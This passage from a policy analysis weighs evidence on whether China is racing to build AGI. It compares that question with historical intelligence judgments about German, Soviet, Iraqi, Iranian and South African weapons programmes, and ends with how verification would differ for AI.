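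### What the American agencies wrote in March 2026

The U.S. intelligence agencies' most recent public view is in the Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), an unclassified report to Congress. The report calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030", but gives no probability or confidence level for this claim. Its overview of China's strategy mentions AI only as a field in which Beijing wants to depend less on the United States.

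Neither passage distinguishes leading in AI generally from building systems that exceed human ability. A country could lead by having the best models, the largest industry or the widest use, and the agencies don't specify which they mean. The only activity they describe is adoption "at scale", at home and abroad. A government could want both leadership and wide adoption without any interest in superhuman AI. The agencies neither assert nor deny that China is sprinting toward superhuman AI, so an official who cites the assessment as proof of a sprint is misreading it.

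The agencies wrote much more precisely about Taiwan. They assess that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, and they use the directive's terms "probably" and "almost certainly" to describe what Beijing will do. A classified version may contain an equally definite judgment on AI. But Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reported the same 2030 goal from the previous year's assessment, and the date matches a plan that China published in 2017. The sentence may therefore restate a public ambition and contain no secret intelligence.

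### The dispute over China's aims

Most of the public argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

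In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the Commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. He found nothing in it to support Helberg's claim that China was racing. Lovely did not say he knew that China wasn't racing, and Helberg may have had other grounds, but Helberg did not reply when Lovely asked.

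Stronger evidence for Helberg's side comes from Chinese executives. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, quotes DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as calling AGI his company's ultimate goal. The heads of Zhipu and Moonshot had made similar statements. Executives' statements have since become more specific. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, has described a system that acts on the world, learns from the results and modifies its own model. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

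The Chinese military's purchasing records show that it wants to use advanced AI, but they are weak evidence that it is trying to build AGI. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the past three years. Units asked for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, coordinate unmanned vehicles and assist with propaganda. One wanted a cyberattack training range compatible with DeepSeek. A military laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips, while Corvino's estimate for all training in China was the equivalent of 128,000. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the state, build China's best models.

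On the other side, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He named DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. He compared only China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes companies competing on efficiency, adoption and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing steers them that way. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Lovely similarly noted that the 2017 plan's target for the industry was not far above an ordinary market forecast. A government that expected superhuman AI by 2030 would presumably have aimed higher.

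These three readings are not independent. Chan works at Brookings and is listed first among the five authors on RAND's report, and much of the Brookings commentary closely matches his testimony. All three readings also rely on public documents, so they would miss a decision that Beijing had kept secret. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case in its debate, especially about government policy. In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for developing AGI, but the Chinese phrase could also mean "general-purpose AI", and the official *People's Daily* soon explained it in that sense. A ministry then offered funding under the same heading for data centres with only 1,024 chips each.

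In a comment on Lovely's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarised the impressions of Steve Hsu, who had met investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. In this account, China had no Manhattan Project for AI, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on a training run without enthusiastic backing from the top. People assumed that China could catch up a few years after any breakthrough and make the money. Hsu's conclusion deserves extra weight because it went against his long-held view that Chinese science would overtake the West, but it is one visitor's impression, summarised by somebody else, and it is two years old.

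The two sides are mostly describing different groups. On this evidence, China's government had likely not ordered a national sprint to AGI when Chan testified, but several Chinese companies were very likely trying to build it. For the rival premise, the companies matter at least as much as the government, because a capability is no less dangerous if it started as a commercial product.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

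A rival that wanted the leader to slow down would have a motive to look restrained, so evidence about its aims is worth more the harder it is to fake. The table lists kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What one would expect from a restrained rival | How a racing rival could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Leaders promise not to build superhuman AI | Make the same promise |
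| Published plans | Targets for using AI, none for surpassing people | Keep the real target out of the published plan |
| Budgets | Money goes to applications and to serving users | Record training costs under another heading |
| Procurement | Agencies buy finished models in modest numbers | Buy the rest through secret contracts |
| Allocation of chips | No cluster does frontier training | Hide a cluster, at the expense of other users |
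| Binding limits on laboratories | Every developer obeys a cap and loses business by it | Enforce the cap in public and run a hidden laboratory |

Two remarks by President Trump in November show why speeches are weak evidence of a country's intentions. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that he told a summit in Shenzhen on November 19 that America would not allow anything "to control or stifle" superintelligence. The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A Chinese analyst could quote either remark to support almost any view of American intentions.

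Xi's calls for international cooperation are no better as evidence, and they also serve his campaign for influence in developing countries. That same week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article is somewhat better evidence than a speech to foreigners, because the journal's readers are mainly Party members and officials take cues from it. But it did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as only the journal's opinion.

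Plans are harder to fake than speeches, because a misleading plan would also misdirect the thousands of local officials who act on it. China's plans mostly concern adoption. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, however, describes local initiatives in that city as supporting "China's march to general AI". Wuhan's computing networks were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, about 2% of the national total in the government speech quoted earlier, if the two figures use the same precision. A local project of that size shows that some officials believe in AGI, but it is far from a national program.

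Spending figures used to support the sceptics. Chan compared the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Chinese spending has risen quickly since. ByteDance was preparing to raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and Tencent's rose by 176% in a year, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean report from November 2026. Hsu's claim that nobody in China was putting in the money now looks out of date. But these sums don't show what the money is for. The amount of text that ByteDance's chatbot handles each day nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, so even a company with no interest in AGI would have needed many more chips.

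Procurement records are useful because the military publishes them for its suppliers, who need accurate information to bid. False notices would therefore disrupt its own purchasing. But the military can omit notices with little harm to itself, so the records can establish that it wants something but cannot rule out that it wants more.

How a country uses the chips it already has is better evidence of what it wants, because a chip in a training cluster cannot also serve customers. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, yet spread them thinly over many small sites. On that view, nobody with the power to pool the chips believed in AGI strongly enough to do it. But there are other possible explanations. RAND thinks Beijing allocates chips wastefully, and local governments may have wanted their own data centres.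 DeepSeek's decision in November to favour training over its chatbot's users suggests that it, at least, is racing. The best test will come if chips become more plentiful, because building one enormous training cluster would then be stronger evidence of racing than adding small sites and serving more users.

China already has binding rules for AI companies, but they restrict public release rather than training. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the public. This licensing shows that Beijing will accept delays for the sake of political control, but a laboratory can still train a stronger model while it waits. New limits could be equally misleading as evidence of restraint. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models.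 Those restrictions would limit what foreigners could test, but they wouldn't slow research.

Restraint would require a limit on development itself, such as a cap on the computing used to train any one model, and the limit would have to apply to every laboratory, including those that work for the military. Outsiders should be able to see the limit hurting the companies, through lost sales, researchers moving to other fields, and training clusters being used for customer service instead. China should also have kept to the limit at least once when breaking it would have been tempting, such as after an American release that left Chinese models far behind.

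Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state that had given up the race would impose and visibly enforce such a cap with a probability of 0.3, while a state still racing would do so with a probability of 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 15. An official who began with a 0.8 probability of a live threat would lower it to 0.21 after seeing an enforced cap, which is below even the Case 1 threshold. Finding no cap would change the estimate much less, raising it only to 0.85, because most states that had given up the race would not have imposed one either.

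### From having no plan to posing no threat

Even if China has no AGI plan, that doesn't show it poses no threat, because companies can reach the frontier without one. The American companies that lead the field set out to build AGI for their own reasons. A Chinese analyst who looked for an official American AGI program in 2024 would have found only a commission recommending one, and would have been badly wrong to conclude that the United States was out of the race.

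The label can also mislead. The rival premise concerns whatever capability the racing side fears, which might be automated hacking or AI that builds better AI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. A company that never mentions superintelligence could still build a system that trains its own successor to save money. Analysts should look for work on the feared capability itself and give less weight to what Chinese officials call it.

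The absence of a public AGI plan is some evidence that the threat has lapsed. Suppose the probability of finding no such plan is 0.95 if the threat has lapsed and 0.7 if it is live, since a live threat could come from companies or a secret program. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, which would lower an official's probability that the threat is live from 0.8 to 0.75. Chan's testimony could therefore be entirely correct without justifying much of a slowdown.

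If Hsu was right that China prefers to follow, China might stop if America did. But it might also see a chance to take the lead. Evidence about what Chinese leaders want while America is ahead cannot settle what they would want if America paused.

### From capability to intent

The opposite mistake is to infer from strong models and large data centres that a government has decided to race. On Taiwan, American intelligence agencies write that China's military is making progress on the capabilities it would need to seize the island, but they judge its leaders' plans separately. A careful assessment of AI would also judge a rival's capabilities and plans separately.

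Capability and intent are easy to confuse in AI because frontier models have so many uses. A government that wanted only better factories and a stronger army would still want good models and plenty of chips. We would therefore expect high scores like Kimi K3's whether China was racing to AGI or pursuing the plans Chan describes. The scores greatly raise the probability that China could continue at the frontier, but they are much weaker evidence of why it wants to. The reverse error is to treat a target for 2030 as evidence that China will meet it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI, criticises American commentators for "mistaking ambitions as achievements" in this way.

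A rival's weakness does not reveal its intent either. ChinaTalk's two debaters disagree about whether China lacks clusters on the American scale because it isn't interested or because of export controls. If a rival has the chips and skill to train a frontier model and still does not, its inaction is much stronger evidence of what it wants.

### How quickly intentions change

Intentions can change much faster than chip supply. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in early 2025, its founder, Liang, had met the premier and Xi. According to Chan, Chinese chipmakers hoped to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold over one to two years. China's own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines was probably still years from commercial use. A Chinese leader who decided to race could not get those machines any sooner, but could order companies to pool the chips they already had.

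Gwern expects a Chinese decision to race to come as a reaction to American success. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay based on the comment to Lovely, Gwern grants that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing, but argues that a public American success would show Xi what he had missed. Xi might then declare an emergency and start a Chinese program that could catch up in a year. Gwern asks what the winner would do with that year, and doubts that advocates of racing have an answer. The scenario is a guess about one man's reaction, but the 2023 Politburo statement, which came a few months after the release of ChatGPT, is a small precedent for Beijing responding to an American product.

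A government that slows down because its rival seems restrained must therefore leave itself time to respond if the rival speeds up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and would need three months to notice that the rival had begun to sprint, then another month to return to full speed. If the rival could close one month of the gap every month, the leader would have to keep four months of its lead in reserve and could give up only two. If better intelligence let it notice the sprint within a month, it could give up four months just as safely.

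## Past weapons programmes that had stopped, or seemed to have

Governments have had to decide before whether a foreign weapons program was still a threat. In the six cases below, captured papers, satellites, defectors or inspectors eventually revealed most of the truth. We can therefore compare the facts with what officials believed at the time, and see whether they changed course when they learned they had been wrong.

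### Germany's atomic project

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the memo on his blog Restricted Data, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. They did know as much, but at about that time German officials were deciding that a bomb would take an immense effort they could not spare, so the work stayed at the scale of research. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fears were genuine, though they also supported his case for speeding up his own work.

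By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic program was making no real progress. FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, dates the British conclusion to that summer. British agents could account too easily for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist, and they saw no attempt to build anything on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was not persuaded and replied in January 1944 that this evidence was "indirect and negative". Before he could disregard the possibility of a German bomb, he wanted an explanation for the reports that Germany had enough uranium and for its scientists' early interest in the problem.

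Groves (1945) reported in his *Memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson* that Germany had taken 1,200 tons of uranium from Belgium, and that 29 laboratories and 31 companies in 54 cities had worked on atomic energy. These were all inputs, like a rival's chips, and did not show how far the Germans had got.

Groves also had better evidence than he acknowledged. His own project had taught him how large a bomb program had to be. By April 1945 its Tennessee site alone employed about 79,000 people, and a German effort of similar size would have been hard to miss. The British had not found one, which was fairly strong evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb. The main objection was that the Germans might not need so large an effort. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the American bomb, never ruled out that they would find another way to enrich uranium.

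Letters between German physicists settled the matter. Groves had created a unit of soldiers and scientists, called Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and search for German atomic research. According to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Alsos arrived in Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. It found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They refused to reveal anything useful, and their support staff knew nothing. But ordinary correspondence in the physicists' offices and homes showed that in August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor. They had not separated a useful amount of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb. The Americans had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had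 been in 1940.

The letters were strong evidence because nobody had written them for the Allies to read. They also showed which steps the Germans had not yet taken, whereas the British could report only that they saw no large program. Historians have since criticised other parts of Goudsmit's account. Walker argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the German effort was a nuclear weapons program and that its scientists knew what they were doing. If he is right, Goudsmit misjudged their purpose and competence, but the Germans were still years from a bomb.

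The news affected one decision almost at once. General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science adviser, whether the army should attack Germany faster, even if that meant more casualties, to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them.

Groves took longer to be convinced. In March 1945 he wrote that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. On 23 April he told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that a German bomb no longer seemed possible in that war, almost three years after Germany had decided not to give the bomb priority. Groves's aide Robert Furman had expected to close Alsos down as soon as it found that Germany had made no progress. Instead, the government enlarged it in January 1945, and Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence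 was by then beginning to turn towards the Soviet Union.

German physicists made the opposite mistake. According to *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995), ten of them believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima while in British custody.

### Why almost nobody left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that his purpose in being there "ceased to be" once it became evident towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

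Rotblat had begun to doubt the German threat earlier, reasoning that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. But *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes an interview in which he said he stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. A correspondent of his wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that the deciding news came from Alsos, through the head of the British team, James Chadwick. A biography, *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), calls the circumstances of his departure far more complicated than the moral account Rotblat published forty years later, though no less noble. Rotblat had left his wife in Poland, and security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He said they later conceded that the file was worthless.

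Wellerstein describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project. Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed. Some wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb. He could not argue with them, because the head of security had forbidden him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

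Groves's memorandum shows how little the case for the project had come to depend on Germany. He wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan", and he reported that Japan had no prospect of building a bomb either. He still estimated that the project would spend $892 million in the year from July 1945, on top of about $1.95 billion already spent or committed. His reasons for continuing were to win the war sooner and to keep the American lead in atomic energy afterwards.

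Whether or not they were good enough, neither of these reasons was the lesser-evil justification that had brought Rotblat to Los Alamos. Bush had seen the difference in 1943, when he told President Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would change if its target were Japan. By June 1944 Stimson was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. Nobody stopped the project to ask whether the new purpose justified the same work. By then it had factories, a budget and a nearly finished bomb, and it could continue under whichever justification remained.

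### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. In a special estimate that December, the CIA (1957) forecast that the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap".

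*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter declassified in 2011, describes how analysts reached their forecasts. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June two CIA officials accepted the claim as fact in an official paper. Outsiders could see little of the program. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, even the annual May Day parade often hid as much as it revealed, because the Soviets knew how closely foreigners were watching.

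A shortage of test flights did change the analysts' minds. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, it counted only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace and was not the crash effort analysts had assumed. But it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. The agencies then based the low end of their forecasts on what one missile factory could produce and the high end on what two could, assuming that the Soviets would deploy the missiles they were able to make.

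The table compares these forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets had, which American analysts worked out later in the 1960s. The revised figure of 10 to 25 refers to September 1961.

| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Revised estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | None | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | 4 |
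| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | None | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

For mid-1961, the joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the agencies' estimates from the previous year, which ranged from 200 missiles (the Air Force) to 50 (the Army and Navy). Even the lowest was more than twelve times the true figure. When experts all make the same assumption, the range of their opinions is a poor guide to how uncertain one should be.

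The analysts all assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they were testing. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these missiles, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to concentrate on a smaller successor. The Soviets kept testing the first missile, so the analysts had no sign of the decision. But the analysts did know that nobody had yet identified a launch site, as Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, reported in February 1960.

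New evidence arrived in 1961. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits it to the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, while Parkinson and Potter also mention informants and intercepted communications. In September the agencies issued an estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department has since published with its sources blacked out. The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty.

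The estimate was still slightly too high for 1961, partly because the agencies allowed for sites they might have missed. But its forecast for mid-1963 was right, because the analysts understood why the current number was so small. They expected the number to stay low until the new missile was ready, probably in late 1962, and then to rise. The Soviet ICBM program was between two generations of missile in 1961, which made it look stalled. A Chinese laboratory that released nothing for a year while it prepared a much larger training run could also look stalled.

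The photographs also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. A British or German official who heard only that the missile gap had closed would have been misled about the danger to their own country.

The Air Force disagreed again. It believed the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 two years later. It also thought they wanted decisive superiority over the United States, which gave it reason to expect large numbers. The other agencies thought such a force would be too costly and risky for the Soviets to build.

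The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous" and says better photography allowed policy makers to change course. "Reasonable" is fair to analysts who had few sources, but less so to those who took Khrushchev at his word. Policy makers changed course mainly in what they said in public. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. Yet the United States went on building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Supporters of the buildup could point out that the Soviets were building too, and had overtaken the United States in ICBMs by 1970. But that argument relied on a forecast about the late 1960s, while voters in the 1960 election had heard about a gap that would supposedly open almost immediately.

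### Soviet biological weapons

Analysts made the opposite error about Soviet biological weapons, and it lasted longer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of the three governments that held the official copies. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its secret program, much of it through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products.

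A warning came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

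By the 1980s the United States was openly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments did not know how large the Soviet programme was. Satellites were little help, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon, and both fit inside an ordinary building. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the decisive evidence after he defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

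Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to privately press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered an end to it. But Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped.

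The case shows the danger of relying on signatures and on the absence of visible facilities. Senior defectors could describe the program because they had run parts of it, and Pasechnik named specific institutes that the two governments could ask about. But a defector's account is reliable only if the defector is, as the American government discovered in Iraq.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq hid parts of these programs from inspectors for years. Inspectors left in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until late 2002. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.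 The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question because it did not find the evidence compelling.

Some of the evidence was false. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made his story up. American analysts relied largely on reports from German intelligence and had almost no direct contact with him. They also misread real evidence, such as Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

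Hussein Kamel, a better-placed source, had truthfully told inspectors after defecting to Jordan in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programs. But his defection also led Iraq to hand over a huge collection of documents about work it had concealed, including its biological program. Outsiders gave more weight to this evidence that Iraq had lied than to Kamel's statement that it had disarmed.

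In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and demanded a complete declaration of its programs. Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages in December. It could not document what had happened to all its old weapons, partly because it had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, warned the Council not to conclude that unaccounted-for weapons still existed, though he did not rule it out. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

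The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to find the weapons, published its main report in the autumn of 2004. The group found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year, and that it had given up its biological program by the mid-1990s. The group also believed that Saddam wanted to rebuild at least some of these programs once economic sanctions ended.

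According to the Survey Group, he allowed some doubt about his weapons to persist because he feared Iran and wanted its leaders to think he still had them. He also wanted the United Nations to believe that he had disarmed, so that it would lift the sanctions. One message could not serve both purposes. (Why a weak state might bluff in this way is a question for the theory of deception.)

This time the truth emerged too late to affect the decision to invade. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already found that analysts treated ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons programs and played down evidence to the contrary. If an official treats finding weapons as proof of a program and finding none as proof that the program is well hidden, no inspection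 can make that official think a program is less likely. American officials who distrust every sign of Chinese weakness could make the same mistake, as could Chinese officials who read every American call for a slowdown as a trick.

### Iran

In 2005, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a new estimate completed in November 2007, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, they had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. According to press reports at the time, the new evidence included intercepted conversations in which Iranian military officers discussed the halt. The confidence levels differed because direct evidence of an order to stop can be very strong, but agencies cannot rule out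 a recent order to restart that they failed to detect.

Critics objected mainly to what the estimate counted as a weapons program. A footnote limited the term to designing a weapon and secretly working on producing nuclear material. It excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran was continuing at declared sites and called civilian. Enriching enough uranium is usually the slowest part of building a bomb, so Iran could halt everything the definition covered and still get closer to having one. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, made this criticism in the *Washington Post* that December. The agencies had defined the term, but many readers noticed only the finding that the weapons program had stopped.

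In his memoirs, President George W. Bush wrote that the estimate made military action much harder to justify, because his own intelligence agencies had said that Iran had no active weapons program. International sanctions continued, and the Security Council added more in 2008 and 2010.

The IAEA published its own assessment in December 2015, as part of the nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. It concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some of it afterwards. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it found no credible sign of any such work after 2009. The American agencies were therefore broadly right about the halt, and right to be less sure about what followed. Documents that Israel took from an archive in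 Tehran in 2018 suggest that Iranian officials had planned in 2003 to continue parts of the work less visibly.

A claim that China had halted its "AGI program" would need a similar footnote. If the claim meant that one laboratory had cancelled its largest training run, while China kept stockpiling chips and improving its training methods, the halt might barely delay a determined successor.

### South Africa

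South Africa is the exception, because its government had ended its program and wanted the world to believe that it had. It had built six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the program until March 1993. IAEA inspectors, who had been checking South Africa's nuclear material since late 1991, then had to establish whether the country had declared everything.

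The inspectors used the operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared the result with the amount they found. They also interviewed former staff, visited the places where the bombs had been built and stored, and checked that South Africa had made its test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The government had already destroyed the design documents, so the inspectors could not check everything against documents, but it invited them to visit any site they reasonably asked to see. By September 1993 they had found no indication that material was missing or that any part of the program continued.

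Such calculations are never exact, and a small discrepancy in years of production records could hide a meaningful amount of uranium. The inspectors therefore also depended on access and on the government's willingness to answer follow-up questions.

### Comparing the six

The delay in the table runs from the event that analysts misunderstood, or that inspectors had to confirm, to the evidence that largely settled the question.

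| Case | Direction of error | Decisive source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Threat overstated | Captured letters | About 2½ years (mid-1942 to November 1944) |
| Missile gap | Threat overstated | Photographs from above, with other intelligence | About 3 years (1958 to September 1961) |
| Soviet biological weapons | Threat understated | Defectors | About 14 years (1975, when the treaty took effect, to 1989) |
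| Iraq | Threat overstated | Searches and interrogations after the invasion | About 13 years (1991 to 2004) |
| Iran | Halt missed at first | Intercepted conversations, by press accounts | About 4 years (2003 to 2007) |
| South Africa | No significant error found | Production records and open access | About 2 years (July 1991 to September 1993) |

The table covers only famous cases, so it cannot show how often governments overstate threats. Dramatic failures lead to inquiries and books, while a correct judgment that a minor program has ended may leave only a memo in a closed archive. The table also omits programs that are still secret, so it probably includes too few cases in which governments understated a threat.

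Even so, the cases show that such a question can be settled by direct observation of the feared activity or by evidence from people who took part in it. Evidence about inputs, such as Germany's uranium and Iraq's aluminium tubes, misled people when they assumed they knew what the inputs were for. South Africa could prove its case with uranium records only because inspectors could also see where the uranium had gone.

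Learning the truth about a rival's programme did not reliably change policy. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that it had no German rival, and kept producing missiles after learning that there was no missile gap. A government that says it is racing only because of a rival could guard against this by stating in advance what it would stop doing if the rival dropped out.

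### Where AI differs

All six were state programs, and in most of them a few leaders could stop or redirect the work with an order. Companies build frontier AI, so an intercepted order from a Chinese leader to abandon a national project would not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot had stopped. But companies have to sell what they make, so anyone can test a Chinese model on the day of its release, whereas outsiders could not test Heisenberg's reactor in 1943.

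AI is also more dual-use than most of these technologies, meaning that the same work serves civilian and military purposes. Iran's enrichment plants could supply power stations or bombs, which is why the footnote mattered so much. Designing a warhead has no comparable civilian purpose, but training a frontier AI model has many. The closest parallel is the Soviet biological weapons programme, because Biopreparat could explain most of its equipment as medical, and outsiders needed people inside the programme to tell them what it was for.

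South Africa's method would work poorly for AI because software can be copied. A kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place at a time, so inspectors checking the inventory should eventually discover if it is missing. A developer can copy a model's weights to other drives without changing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors could watch a laboratory delete its best model and still not know whether another copy existed. Counting chips would be closer to what the IAEA did, but it would show only whether a rival could train new models, not which ones it had kept.

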